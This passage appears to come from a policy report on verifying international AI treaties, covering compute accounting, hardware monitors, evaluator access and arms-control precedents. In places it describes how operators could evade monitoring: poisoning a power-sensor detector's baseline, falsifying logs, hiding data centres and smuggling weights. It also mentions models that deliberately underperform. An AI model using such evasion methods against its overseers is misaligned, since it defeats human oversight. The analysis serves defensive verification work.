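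Re-running logged work also cannot reveal work that the operator left out of the log. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) proposes a device for every cable between an AI data centre and the outside world. The device would hash all the traffic, overwrite the parts of each data packet where a sender could hide a message, and pass only the hashes to the inspectors. Optical splitters would let the operator see everything the inspectors received, so neither side would have to trust the other's processors. Secret work could still run inside the building, but its results would be hard to get out over the cables. Guards or cameras would have to stop people from carrying the results out on a drive.

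Cankaya and colleagues have published a design and expect a demonstration device to cost about as much as employing a small team of engineers for a few months. Parts of the wider system have reached the pilot stage. In *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*, the hardware firm Amodo describes its own pilot, which combines network taps and re-computation on a rack of Nvidia H200 chips. The startup Lucid Computing runs a test site with H100 servers, where a government-funded team tries to defeat the tools and publishes both the failures and the successes.

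### How many records to check

Re-running everything would take about as much computing as the original work. The IAEA has a similar problem with storerooms full of containers, and it solves it by sampling. Suppose there are N items, d of them are false, and inspectors check n at random. The chance that one particular false item escapes is 1 − n/N, and the chance that all d escape is approximately (1 − n/N)ᵈ. If b is the risk that the inspectors will accept of missing every false item, they can set this expression equal to b and solve for n:

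n = N(1 − b^(1/d))

If 50 of 1,000 declared records are false and inspectors accept a 5% risk of finding none of them, they need to check 59 records, because 1,000 × (1 − 0.05^(1/50)) is just over 58. They need 259 checks if 10 records are false, and 950 if only one is.

Inspectors don't know d, but they can work out how large it would have to be. In nuclear safeguards, d is the number of containers a state would have to tamper with to obtain one significant quantity. An AI treaty could use the same reasoning. If the 1,000 records cover equal shares of a data centre's work and a forbidden training run would take up 5% of it, hiding the run would require 50 false records. But training an existing model further for a dangerous task might take less computing than a single record covers. In that case, inspectors would have to check almost every record.

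The formula also assumes that re-running a false record always exposes it. If re-running exposes only four false records in five, the inspectors need 73 checks instead of 59. They must choose the records at random after the developer has handed over the hashes, because a developer who knew the choice in advance would make sure those records were genuine.

Cankaya and colleagues calculate that 3,200 random checks of a very large log, whatever its exact size, have a 96% chance of exposing an operator who falsifies 0.1% of the records. A smaller percentage can still amount to many records and is harder to detect. An operator who falsified 100,000 requests out of a billion, or 0.01%, would escape 3,200 checks nearly three times in four.

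Checking declared records cannot reveal an undeclared data centre. Inspectors could re-run all 1,000 records, find every one correct and still not know about a data centre whose operator had submitted none.

### Running a secret test on secret weights

In an evaluation, the developer usually doesn't want to hand over the model's weights, and the evaluator doesn't want to reveal the questions. Some AI chips have a feature called confidential computing that is meant to protect both. It keeps a program and its data encrypted everywhere except inside the protected part of the chip, so even the owner of the machine can't read them.

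Both sides first read and approve the test program. The developer then sends the encrypted weights, and the evaluator sends the encrypted questions. Before receiving the keys, the chip uses the program's hash to prove that it has loaded the approved program. It then decrypts the weights and questions internally, runs the test, and digitally signs the score together with the hashes of the weights and the program. Each side then knows which model took which test without seeing the other's secrets. According to Baker and colleagues, the UK AI Security Institute has tried a version of this with Anthropic and OpenMined, a non-profit that develops privacy software.

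The signature is only as trustworthy as the chip. Baker and colleagues report that in 2020 a graduate student with a laptop broke an Intel security module that had a high security certification. Intel counted 55 vulnerabilities discovered in 2024 in its own and AMD's confidential-computing and related security technology. Manufacturers often can't repair such flaws after a chip leaves the factory, and replacing four million H100 chips at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI*, a brief by independent scientists, says that confidential computing can already support some forms of verification but is unlikely to withstand attacks by every state.

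*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) reports that current versions on AI chips do not support work spread over several chips, although Nvidia has suggested that its next generation will. This matters because frontier models generally need several chips even to run.

Governments could instead build a data centre together, inspect all its equipment and guard it jointly. Sensitive material would go in, and only a short answer such as "pass" or "fail" would come out. *Verification for International AI Governance*, a 2025 University of Oxford report by Harack, Trager and colleagues, includes this neutral data centre in both its schemes for checking what AI chips do, but nobody has built one yet.

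Even then, a fixed test program can't adapt its questions as a skilled tester would, and if it elicits the model's capabilities poorly, the score will be too low even though its signature is valid. Baker and colleagues suggest using AI agents as testers, because an agent's memory can be erased afterwards, but in July 2025 they were unsure when agents would be good enough. Agents have improved a lot since, but each government would still have to make sure that no other government had tampered with the agent.

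### Accounting for chips

To look for omissions, inspectors need something they can count. The UN Scientific Advisory Board recommends counting compute because frontier AI needs a great deal of it, chips are physical objects, and one company, TSMC in Taiwan, manufactures about 90% of the most advanced ones. Data and algorithms are less suitable because they are easy to copy, and electricity because it has too many other uses.

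In compute accounting, inspectors multiply the number of chips by the hours available, subtract the work they have verified and assess whether the remainder is large enough for a violation. A data centre with 10,000 chips has 7.2 million chip-hours in a 30-day month. If inspectors can account for 95% of them, 360,000 remain, equivalent to 500 chips running all month. That is far too little to train a frontier model from scratch, but it may be more than enough to retrain an existing one or run many copies of it.

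Chip-hours are a loose measure of computation because a chip may use anything from less than 1% to about 90% of its capacity. An operator could finish the declared work quickly, report that it took longer and secretly use the remaining time for other work. Power sensors could help detect this, because different kinds of work draw power in different patterns.

Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, tested a detector that used a current sensor on the power supply of one Nvidia H200. The detector was trained only on permitted work and raised an alarm at anything else. On the test day, Kimpson hid 188 short bursts of training between periods of ordinary use. The detector caught them all, with a median delay of three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work. Earlier detectors were built using examples of forbidden training as well.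 They did well against most disguises, but one caught only 43% of the training hidden by a disguise that was not among its examples.

The weak point is that inspectors have to record permitted work on the operator's own chips. If the operator secretly trains a model during that recording, the detector may learn to treat training as normal. Kimpson found that adding 18 five-second samples of training to the 340 samples that set the alarm level made the detector miss one kind of hidden training, and nothing warned the inspectors that it had stopped working. The experiment also used a model with 168 million weights, thousands of times smaller than a frontier model, and didn't include an operator who adjusted the disguise in response to the detector.

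*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) recommends a blunter method for data centres that are supposed to run models but not train them. Inspectors could allow fast connections within groups of, say, 128 chips but only slow connections between groups. A slow connection can carry the text going in and out, but not the much larger volume of data that groups would need to exchange to train a large model together. This would require only small changes to existing technology, and inspectors would not have to see any of the operator's code.

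Scher and Thiergart argue that physical access can often replace technology that isn't ready. Chips that report their own location, for example, would need new security features that a hostile owner couldn't defeat, but an inspector can already visit a data centre, count the chips and install cameras to check that nobody removes them. This approach would suit the treaty bodies, whose inspectors have decades of experience with seals, cameras and inventories. However, it would replace a technical problem with a political one, because governments would have to let the inspectors in.

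In *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance*, Krawec (2026) looked for an AI counterpart to each of 24 of the International Atomic Energy Agency's tools. The paper discusses three in detail.

| IAEA tool | AI counterpart | Krawec's view of its feasibility |
|---|---|---|
| Database of news, research papers and other open sources | Public database on models, companies and chip shipments | High |
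| Voluntary reports beyond what a state must declare | Developers publish incidents, outside audits and results of red-teaming | Medium |
| Itemised list of all nuclear material at a site | Confidential list of all hardware in a data centre | Low |

The ratings mostly reflect how many people would have to agree. Researchers could build the database without anyone's permission, while the hardware list requires an authority that can demand it. If governments gave a treaty body that power, Krawec's main objection to the hardware list would disappear. Of the three, only the hardware list is essential to compute accounting. The IAEA checks states' reports against inspectors' measurements and other sources. This practice would be useful for AI too, because a false hardware list would have to match customs records and satellite images to go undetected.

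### Looking for hidden data centres

A state would find it very hard to show that it doesn't have a powerful model, though showing that it has one is easy. Weapons inspectors faced this problem in Iraq and Syria, and AI inspectors would face it too, because a state could keep a model in a building it hadn't declared.

Inspectors could search for data centers or track the chips. Scher and Thiergart prefer tracking chips, because developers are getting better at training one model across many sites and a violator may not need one large building. Inspectors would record chips at the factory and check random samples of them until their owners destroyed them. Chips already in circulation are harder to track, because companies have bought millions of them and some buyers may not want to be found.

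*Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) describes ten ways to find undeclared data centres or training, five of which need little or no cooperation from the suspected state.

| Method | What it might reveal | How a state might evade it |
|---|---|---|
| Satellite and infrared images | Cooling equipment and waste heat | Build underground or pump the heat into a large body of water |
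| Power monitoring | Unusually high consumption | Put the data centre inside a power plant |
| Customs records | A sudden rise in chip imports | Use older chips or make them at home |
| Financial records | Large purchases of hardware | Buy through shell companies |
| Whistleblowers | Almost any violation | Keep the team small and secret |

None of these methods is reliable alone, but there is good reason to combine them, because each evasion makes a violation more expensive and usually requires more people. Baker and colleagues therefore treat satellite images as a supplement. A builder can hide a data centre from satellites by putting it under water, but may have to hire one of the few companies that know how to do this.

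The more people know about a secret AI project, the more likely it is that one of them will report it. Baker and colleagues counted 287 people credited with work on GPT-4 and 1,254 with work on Gemini. Regular private meetings with inspectors would give employees a chance to report violations, and money might persuade some of them to do so. Wasil and colleagues cite a US case where three people received $83 million for exposing the misuse of customers' funds at Merrill Lynch. An engineer in a police state would be taking a much greater risk. AI is also doing more of the work of building AI, so a secret project may soon need fewer people who could report it.

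The IAEA has often learned of violations from national intelligence agencies. A treaty body for AI would depend on such tips too, since few governments would accept an international organisation with its own spies. The countries that supplied the tips would have their own interests, and their evidence might be hard for others to check. A site visit could settle many cases, because thousands of AI chips are hard to mistake for anything else. But a government would have to demand the visit, and none has yet used its right to request a challenge inspection under the Chemical Weapons Convention.

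### Uranium is conserved, but weights can be copied

Nuclear accounting works because the amount of material in storage doesn't change on its own. Inspectors take what a plant held at the start of a period, add what arrived, subtract what left and compare the result with what is there at the end. If uranium is missing and measurement error and processing losses don't explain it, it must have been moved elsewhere.

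Copying a model's weights leaves the original in place, so inspectors can't detect copying by checking whether anything is missing. A trillion weights at one byte each take up one terabyte, which fits on a pocket-sized drive. Inspectors can use a hash to identify a copy they find, but not to determine how many others exist. Harack and colleagues say it is extremely difficult to demonstrate credibly that nobody has copied a piece of data.

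A copied model is useless without chips to run it, and chips can't be copied, so tracking chips is the usual answer to the problem of copying. It works well for training, which takes so many chips that they can serve roughly the purpose in AI accounting that uranium does in nuclear safeguards. It works poorly for use, because no system of compute accounting would detect the $50 of computing behind GPT-6.2 Astra's quickest break-in. Baker and colleagues limit their study to the use of thousands of chips over several months, and they acknowledge that a frontier model might be dangerous on a smaller scale. The comparison with uranium also weakens over time, because the compute needed for a given ability keeps falling while the amount of uranium needed for a bomb stays about the same.

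The best approach is to keep model weights inside the data centre and monitor it closely. A developer could also encrypt the weights so that only approved chips could decrypt them. Either measure would require better security than AI companies have now, and neither can help once the weights are public. Verifying the training of new frontier models could therefore resemble nuclear safeguards, but verifying their possession and use would resemble them much less.

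### What exists and how long the rest may take

| Tool | Present state | Time still needed |
|---|---|---|
| Hashing files | Standard software | None |
| Site visits, cameras, interviews, whistleblower programmes | Established in other fields | Little, once governments agree |
| Confidential computing | Available on some AI chips; used in a pilot evaluation | Uncertain for use between rival states |
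| Re-running logged work | Pilot on one rack | A few years for use at scale, according to Harack and colleagues |
| Current sensors | Prototype on one chip | No estimate |
| Device that hashes all traffic | Design | A few months for a demonstration, according to Cankaya and colleagues |
| Secure processor attached to existing AI chips | Proposal | Under two years to design and test one version, according to Scher and Thiergart |
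| New security features inside chips | Proposal | Several years, according to Harack and colleagues |

Harack and colleagues are the most optimistic. They find that states could verify many AI agreements without speculative technology. Some could be verified now, while rules for data-centre computing, which they rate as unverifiable today, could be verified after five years of serious work. They find that detailed rules for mobile devices such as AI-enabled weapons would be very hard to verify, largely for political reasons, and that near-term research and policy could make later agreements cheaper and safer. They reached these conclusions under pessimistic assumptions, including that developers can train large models across many small sites and that algorithms improve quickly.

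Baker and colleagues think states could eventually have all six layers, but that a violator could probably get around the three technical ones until researchers solve a long list of problems. The layers that rely on people could start much sooner. Scher and Thiergart say most of the methods they examined need years of research. The UN Scientific Advisory Board found no consensus on whether verification built into hardware could work between states. The most optimistic experts thought it would take two years and tens of millions of dollars to reach production at scale, and the most pessimistic thought it was impossible.

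The studies agree that verification would need chips, inspectors and a great deal of political will, but they aren't independent of one another, so actual progress is a better guide than their agreement. Miles Brundage worked on both the RAND and Oxford studies, and Aaron Scher also contributed to the Oxford one. Both joined Baker, Harack and Robert Trager of Oxford in the expert discussion behind the UN brief. The Oxford report estimated in July 2025 that devices outside the chip might take only months of focused work. A year later Amodo was still working on a pilot with a single rack, so either the estimate was too optimistic or nobody had made the effort.

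The tools a treaty body needs depend on the claim it is checking. To confirm that a developer tested a certain model, obtained a certain score and now sells that same version, inspectors need only the tools for correctness and don't have to look for hidden data centres. A basic version of this check could begin with hashes and site visits. Inspectors would need nearly everything in the table to confirm that a country has no stronger model, and even then they couldn't be sure that nobody was running a copy.

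## Access to models and the protection of secrets

A hash can prove that an evaluator tested the right model, but the developer still decides how much of it the evaluator may see. Evaluators want deep access because they have to take on trust anything they cannot examine, while developers want to limit access because a model's weights and the methods behind them are most of what an AI company owns. Governments also have secrets to protect, including how their armed forces use AI.

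### What each level of access can show

Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, distinguish three levels of access to a model. With black-box access, evaluators see only the model's inputs and outputs. Grey-box access adds some of its internal signals, and white-box access adds all of them. *Frontier AI Auditing* grades audits of whole companies by how much deception the audit could withstand, and calls the highest grade "treaty-grade".

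| Access | What the evaluator works with | What the evaluator can conclude | What may escape notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public use | The product that customers get | The least that users can get out of the model | Abilities behind the safeguards |
| Unfiltered version | A version without refusals or filters, and its written reasoning | Whether standard tests bring out a dangerous ability | Abilities that need better elicitation; other models |
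| Some internals and documents | Probabilities, further training, internal test reports, interviews | Whether the company ran its tests as described and followed its own release rules | Undisclosed training; skilled fraud |
| Weights, records and staff | Everything in the company, for years | Whether the company has hidden a large training run | Tampered monitoring equipment; collusion |
| Treaty-grade | All of this, plus hardware checks, surprise inspections and several independent teams | Whether the company is keeping to an agreed limit, even if it wants to cheat | Tricks that nobody has thought of |

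Evaluators have to guess much less when they have access to a model's internals. Suppose a model gives the correct short answer to a question about a nerve agent 2% of the time. Evaluators who can only ask the question 30 times have a 55% chance of never seeing that answer. If the developer also shows them the probability that the model assigns to each possible answer, they can read off the 2%. Training the model further on their own data shows them whether an ability is dormant or absent. With white-box access, they could also look for signs that a model is deliberately underperforming, but in January 2026 Charnock and colleagues knew of no outside evaluator who had tried this on a closed frontier model.

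In practice, outside evaluators get limited time and access. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which companies can sign to show that they comply with the AI Act, treats 20 working days as appropriate for most evaluations. The outside evaluators of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 had less than a week. When METR evaluated an OpenAI model, OpenAI assured METR that its findings did not contradict the company's own results, but METR could not check this. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026) gives an outside regulator as the typical example of an investigator with black-box access, who needs the developer's cooperation to see more.

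A treaty between rivals would probably need the highest level of audit. *Frontier AI Auditing* says that a very sceptical party, as a rival government would be, would not rely on the second-highest level when the stakes are very high. The paper guessed in January that treaty-grade audits might become feasible in late 2027 if large investments began soon. It estimates that a few weeks of access to an unfiltered version of a model would cost $300,000 to $600,000, and that either of the two highest levels would cost several million dollars a year. At $5 million a year each, continuous oversight of six developers would cost about a third of the OPCW's annual budget.

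### What developers and governments stand to lose

Each higher level of access gives evaluators more to leak or misuse. An evaluator with the unfiltered version of a model could use it to plan a cyberattack. The probabilities a model assigns to its possible outputs help evaluators measure rare abilities, but an expert can also use them to work out parts of the model's design. Evaluators who work for several companies may unintentionally carry know-how from one to another. Declarations of how a developer uses its chips could also expose secrets, since Baker and colleagues expect them to contain model weights and algorithms.

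Charnock and colleagues think that companies can probably manage these risks. Evaluators can work through an interface that keeps the weights on the developer's servers, use accounts that expire, and read documents in a supervised room. Anyone who breaks a confidentiality agreement can expect a lawsuit. These safeguards are reasonable for a commercial testing firm, but an inspector from a treaty body might secretly report to a government, and the threat of a lawsuit does little to deter intelligence services. Export controls may also forbid a company to show some material to foreign nationals, who would make up most of an international inspectorate. Protected hardware could keep both sides' information secret during a fixed test, but not during interviews or a search through internal documents.

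Military models raise a further problem. A company can publish a test score while keeping its model's weights secret. A defence ministry with a model trained to break into enemy networks has to keep the score secret too, because an enemy could use it to judge how serious the threat is.

### Managed access

Chemical weapons inspectors have dealt with a similar conflict between access and secrecy since 1997. They may inspect sites with secrets to protect, such as pharmaceutical plants and military bases. The OPCW's *Annex on the Protection of Confidential Information* therefore limits the organisation to the minimum information it needs. The treaty also provides for managed access during challenge inspections, so inspectors enter under agreed limits that protect secrets unrelated to compliance.

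The Chemical Weapons Convention's *Annex on Implementation and Verification* requires that the inspected state be told, at least 12 hours before the inspectors land, which site they want to see. If the state objects to the boundary they propose, it has 24 hours to suggest a wider one, and the two sides may then negotiate at the site for up to 72 hours. The state must let the team in within 108 hours of its arrival in the country. Meanwhile, inspectors watch the exits and may search departing vehicles, within agreed limits. No citizen of the accusing or accused state may serve on the team.

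Inside, the state may remove sensitive papers, cover equipment and log off computers. It may restrict chemical analysis to whether listed chemicals are present, have the inspectors choose a sample of buildings rather than see them all, or admit only one inspector to the most sensitive rooms. In return, it must make "every reasonable effort" to show in some other way that anything it hides is innocent. For example, it may lift a corner of a cover or let inspectors look into a room from the doorway.

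Some of these compromises would work well for AI. A test that reports only whether a model exceeds a threshold resembles a chemical analysis that reports only whether sarin is present. Inspectors could choose a random sample of training records, as they do with buildings. But an AI inspection could not continue if the state logged off its computers.

The timetable would not work either. A state that used every delay could have five days between the notice and the inspectors' entry. Traces of a nerve agent are hard to remove in that time, but an engineer can delete a model in minutes. The exit rules exempt pedestrians and private cars, so someone could first take away a copy of a frontier model on a drive that fits in a coat pocket. An AI treaty would have to let inspectors immediately freeze and log a data centre's storage and network traffic, which few operators would welcome if the centre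 serves millions of customers.

### Why nobody has requested a challenge inspection

Governments have practised challenge inspections many times. Tucker (2002), in *The Conduct of Challenge Inspections Under the Chemical Weapons Convention*, records that eight countries, including Britain, India, Pakistan and the United States, had held trial runs. John Walker of the British Foreign Office concluded from the British trials that inspectors can be given some form of access to any building, however sensitive. Inspectors in the trials also became suspicious of hosts who seemed too helpful.

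By then the convention had been in force for five years and nobody had requested a real inspection, although Washington had repeatedly accused Iran of violations and Cuba had accused the United States. Tucker points to politics, fear of a retaliatory inspection and the need to protect intelligence sources. An accuser has to supply the information behind its suspicion, and the accused may work out who provided it. The accuser also risks embarrassment. Tucker thought inspectors were unlikely to find filled munitions and more likely to find a pattern of oddities, which a government can dispute for years.

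In April 2018, a week after a chemical attack in the Syrian town of Douma, the United States, Britain and France bombed three sites in Syria. *Requesting a Challenge Inspection Against Syria Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2019) argues that they should have requested an inspection instead. States also have less confrontational options. The International Peace Institute (2017) notes that the OPCW can investigate an alleged attack when a member asks for assistance. It adds that the Director-General can start an investigation after other serious allegations, though he took a narrower view of his powers in Sudan's case.

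All these reasons would apply to AI. A government that suspected a secret model would probably have learned of it from a spy or an intercepted message. The United States would hesitate to demand entry to a Chinese laboratory if China could demand entry to Anthropic's in return. Governments are therefore unlikely to use a right to inspect that depends on accusing another government. Routine visits would be more useful because they require no accusation.

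### The biological weapons protocol of 2001

The United States rejected a draft verification protocol to the Biological Weapons Convention that included routine visits. By 2001 governments had negotiated over the protocol for more than six years. States would have declared their biological defence programmes and certain other facilities, and an inspectorate would have visited some of them at random and investigated suspected violations. The talks collapsed after the American negotiator, Donald Mahley, told the other delegations in July 2001 that his government would not accept the protocol. He argued that it would not catch cheats and would endanger both biological defence work and companies' confidential information.

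Commercial secrecy was thus only one of the objections, but it was a real concern. A company can grow an entire stock of a valuable microbe from one small sample, so an inspector who took a swab could leave with the product of years of research. Model weights pose a similar risk because a copy works as well as the original. Governments also knew the danger of having no inspectors. The Soviet Union had run a secret biological weapons programme while it belonged to the convention, and the world learned of it from defectors.

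Wasil and colleagues conclude from cases like this that governments will probably accept transparency about AI in proportion to the danger they see.

### Danger and verification in 31 agreements

If that is right, past treaties on more dangerous weapons should have stricter verification. *Trust but Quantify*, by Wan, Miars and colleagues, tested this on 31 arms-control agreements. The Alva Myrdal Centre for Nuclear Disarmament at Uppsala University published it in September 2026, after a two-day research sprint in April. The study scores each agreement from 0 to 100 on six features. The number of verification mechanisms and the depth of access count most, followed by whether inspections start automatically and how many stages of a weapon's life they cover. The independence of the inspectors and the use of states' own satellites and other monitoring count least.

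| Agreement | Subject | Score |
|---|---|---|
| START I | US and Soviet long-range nuclear weapons | 59 |
| New START | US and Russian long-range nuclear weapons | 57 |
| INF Treaty | US and Soviet intermediate-range missiles | 54 |
| Iran nuclear deal | Iran's nuclear programme | 49 |
| Open Skies | Observation flights | 36 |
| Biological Weapons Convention | Biological weapons | 19 |
| Antarctic Treaty | Military activity in Antarctica | 17 |
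| Seabed Treaty | Nuclear weapons on the ocean floor | 14 |

On average, agreements on high-risk weapons scored 14 points higher than those on low-risk weapons, but there were large exceptions. Biological weapons can kill as many people as nuclear weapons, yet the Biological Weapons Convention scored about a third as much as START I. Wan and colleagues conclude that politics explains these exceptions better than danger does. The United States and the Soviet Union each had weapons for the other to inspect and the power to insist on inspections, so both accepted strict rules.

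The Iran deal fits this explanation badly, because inspectors checked only Iran, which accepted them in return for sanctions relief. The scores also depend on weights that the researchers chose, though readers can change them in the published tool. The weights matter a lot for the Antarctic Treaty, which scores only 17 even though it allows observers from its leading members to enter any station at any time, which is about as deep as access gets.

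For AI, Wan and colleagues expect governments to accept reporting duties and checks triggered by specific events, but they think deep access to systems and training data will be much harder to obtain. The history of the superpowers suggests an exception for the United States and China, since both have frontier developers to inspect and each can offer the other access in return.

### Inspectors inside the companies

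*An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* (Choussat and Khoja, 2026) proposes "whole-lab inspection", in which American inspectors would work inside China's frontier AI companies and Chinese inspectors inside America's. They would walk around offices and data centres, question staff, and have read-only access to messages, work logs, code and records of how the chips are used. They could see everything that a company's head of security can see, but could not operate anything. Choussat and Khoja, of the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, want the inspections to enforce a slowdown, including limits on AI systems that do AI research. The same inspectors could also watch a capability evaluation from start to finish and learn about models that the company uses only internally.

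The plan is attractive because it needs no new technology. According to Choussat and Khoja, most AI companies already record employees' screens and keystrokes and log every experiment. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* likewise rates physical inspection as ready for use, though it notes that visits take a lot of labour and leave gaps between them. Resident inspectors would fill those gaps, as American inspectors did at Votkinsk.

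An obvious objection to letting inspectors read a company's code is that it would legalise espionage. Choussat and Khoja reply that AI companies already leak badly, because employees change jobs and talk, spies can bribe or threaten insiders, and hackers can get in through software or tampered hardware. All of this is plausible, but an inspector with a login could read the whole code base every day, while a thief takes risks to get fragments that may be out of date. Choussat and Khoja also compare the plan to the inspections in which Russians and Americans counted each other's warheads. But reading a company's code shows exactly how its models work, whereas the warheads were counted under covers that hid how they worked.

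Theft of the weights would be worse, because it could put a dangerous model in the hands of people not bound by any agreement. Inspectors could have read-only access to logs without access to the weights, and a treaty could require the company to keep the weights on machines that no inspector can reach. The inspectors would then have to trust the company about the weights, which matter most, or rely on hashes and protected hardware.

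Another objection is that inspectors can't check sites they don't know about. To find them, Choussat and Khoja would track chips through the leading chipmakers' production and sales records and check satellite images and electricity use, but the millions of chips already sold would remain a problem. They suggest that if either country refused to take part, the other could slow it down with export controls, sabotage of suppliers or cyberattacks on training runs. But a government that expects sabotage has a strong reason not to tell foreigners where its data centres are.

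The plan is most plausible in the situation Choussat and Khoja have in mind, after a scare serious enough to make both governments stop racing. Stolen methods would be worth less if neither government could use them in a large training run without the other noticing. Two governments that still hoped to win the race would be much harder to persuade.

### When the result itself is dangerous

Even if evaluators steal nothing, their results are a new secret to protect. Transcripts from testing a model on biological weapons may name suitable pathogens, and a report on safeguards may describe how to get around them. Charnock and colleagues suggest removing such details or showing them only to evaluators with strong security.

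Removing details from a report does not help if the conclusion itself is dangerous. Every government learned from the bombing of Hiroshima that an atomic bomb would work, which had been one of the American programme's most valuable secrets. If evaluators reported that a model could design a new nerve agent, other developers and anyone with access to a comparable model would similarly learn that the attempt was worth making.

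The clearest example so far is from cryptography. In a joint statement on 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI announced that their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet (Anthropic, 2026). The researchers had been testing unreleased models, partly to learn what the models could do before release. The companies promptly told the US government and consulted it on what to disclose and when. They restricted access to the findings and did not publish their methods or say exactly when they made the discoveries. They said that the newer post-quantum standards were unaffected and urged everyone to switch to them.

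Withholding the details protected people who had not yet replaced their cryptography, but it had drawbacks. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) describes a week of conflicting warnings that rattled markets. Outsiders could not judge how serious the weaknesses were. Rival laboratories still learned the most useful fact, which is that such weaknesses exist and AI models can find them. The companies evidently accepted this because defenders will not replace their cryptography unless someone tells them to.

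A treaty body would have found it hard to act in the same way. Under Article IX of the Chemical Weapons Convention, the Director-General must promptly send the final report of a challenge inspection to every member state. Under a similar rule, a report on broken cryptography would go to more than 190 governments, many of which have intelligence agencies that would rather exploit the weakness than fix it. Telling only the developer's home government would carry the same risk on a smaller scale, because that government also has an intelligence agency, and other members would suspect it of exploiting its head start.

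An AI treaty would therefore need a rule for disclosing dangerous results before the first one arrived. The body might tell all members at once that a model had crossed a threshold, give the details only to those who could repair the damage, and release them more widely after a fixed period. The first announcement would still reveal that the ability exists. That is hard to avoid, because governments cannot carry out the duties a threshold triggers unless they know that a model has crossed it.

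### When a state refuses

All these arrangements assume that the state lets the inspectors in. Iran has not let the IAEA into the nuclear sites that Israel and the United States bombed in June 2025. After a second war began in February 2026, the agency withdrew its inspectors. In September its Director General, Rafael Grossi, said that inspectors had done no checks in Iran for more than six months, except one at the Bushehr power plant in June, according to Anadolu Agency's *UAEA Başkanı Grossi, küresel nükleer silahlanmaya karşı uyarıda bulundu*.

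The gap concerns the material that inspectors are meant to monitor. The Associated Press's *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed* (2026) reports that Iran had 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to up to 60%, which is close to weapons grade and enough for as many as ten bombs if enriched further. Inspectors are supposed to check such material every month. The agency also does not know the exact location of an enrichment plant at Isfahan that Iran told it about in June 2025. Inspectors were due to visit the plant on the day the bombing started.

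Iran does not dispute that it has obligations. It says it will resume full inspections when conditions allow, but cannot while the American president threatens to bomb its nuclear facilities again. It has also told the IAEA that expecting normal inspections under continuous attack is "materially impracticable", according to *Routine nuclear inspections ‘impossible’ amid aggression* (2026), a report by the Iranian state outlet Press TV. Iran also complained to the IAEA about an American reward of up to $20 million for information on its nuclear programme, and demanded that the agency keep what it knows confidential. These arguments are convenient for a government with something to hide, but the fear behind them has some basis, because an attacker could use an inspector's list of sites to choose targets. A list of data centres would carry the same risk, which Baker and colleagues suggest states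 could reduce through deterrence and by shielding the buildings.

The IAEA has used the means it has to regain access. It reported the gap to its members as a proliferation concern and offered to return gradually. In October Grossi told the UN Security Council that access was "Iran's legal obligation" (Al-Monitor, *UN nuclear watchdog chief urges Iran to grant access*, 2026). In November the United States, Britain, France and Germany accused Iran of "stonewalling" at a meeting of the agency's board (Murphy, *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume*, 2026). None of this restored access, and by November the agency had been unable to account for the uranium for a year and a half. The agency's earlier measurements are still useful, however, because Iran will one day have to explain what happened to the 440.9 kilograms. An AI evaluation from June 2025 would be almost useless now, since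 the developer could have replaced the model several times.

In Syria, persistence eventually got inspectors some answers. In 2020 the OPCW's investigators found reasonable grounds to believe that Syrian government forces had carried out several chemical attacks in March 2017. Arms Control Law's *Syria stands formally accused of violating the Chemical Weapons Convention* notes that the secretariat had never before formally accused a member of using chemical weapons. The government kept denying the attacks, and Russia shielded it in the Security Council. The IAEA also had unanswered questions about Syria's past nuclear work. Global Issues' *IAEA chief underscores commitment to nuclear safety and verification* (2026) reports that the agency settled them after the fall of Bashar al-Assad, when a new government cooperated, and that Grossi now cites the case as a success. A treaty body can keep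 a file open until a government changes its mind or loses power, but the danger from AI is unlikely to take that long to arrive.

When a major power refuses to cooperate, a treaty body has even fewer options. In 2024 the United States determined that Russia had used chemical weapons against Ukrainian troops. Russia lost its seat on the OPCW's Executive Council and faced American sanctions, but as of November 2024 the OPCW had not officially investigated Russia, according to Wasil. The laboratories that found tear gas in Ukraine's samples could not determine who had used it. Russia also stopped inspections under New START in August 2022 and suspended its participation six months later, citing Western support for Ukraine. Both sides said they would respect the limits on warheads, but neither could check the other's compliance any longer, and the treaty expired in February 2026. None of the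 top four agreements in the Uppsala ranking is in operation today.

*Frontier AI Auditing* recommends that auditors assume the worst when a company refuses access without a good reason, as financial auditors do. A treaty could adopt the same rule by treating such a refusal as a failed evaluation, which would trigger the same duties. This would make stalling less attractive but would not force a powerful state to carry out those duties.

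A treaty body would have one advantage over nuclear inspectors because it could test any model on sale without asking permission. It could also download open weights and examine them in detail, much as the OPCW's laboratories could analyse soil from Ukraine without Russia's consent. It would not have this access to models that a company or an army keeps private.

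## How treaty bodies could work with national AI regulators

To examine a model that is not on sale, a treaty body would need help from a government with authority over the developer. Several governments now have offices that test AI models or regulate the companies that make them, and a treaty could divide the work with these offices in three ways, each of which has a working precedent in arms control. The treaty body could test models itself, together with national staff. It could leave the testing to national evaluators and accredit them, which means checking regularly that they are competent. Or it could collect the national offices' reports and compare them.

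### Joint testing, as with Euratom

The European Atomic Energy Community, or Euratom, dates from 1957, like the IAEA. Its inspectors work for the European Commission and check civil nuclear material throughout the EU. During the negotiations on the Non-Proliferation Treaty, several Euratom members did not want a second inspectorate in their plants, while the Soviet Union objected that Western Europe would be inspecting itself if Euratom alone did the checks. In 1973 the two organisations and the Euratom members without nuclear weapons signed a compromise. Euratom kept its inspectors, and the IAEA gained the right to verify their findings.

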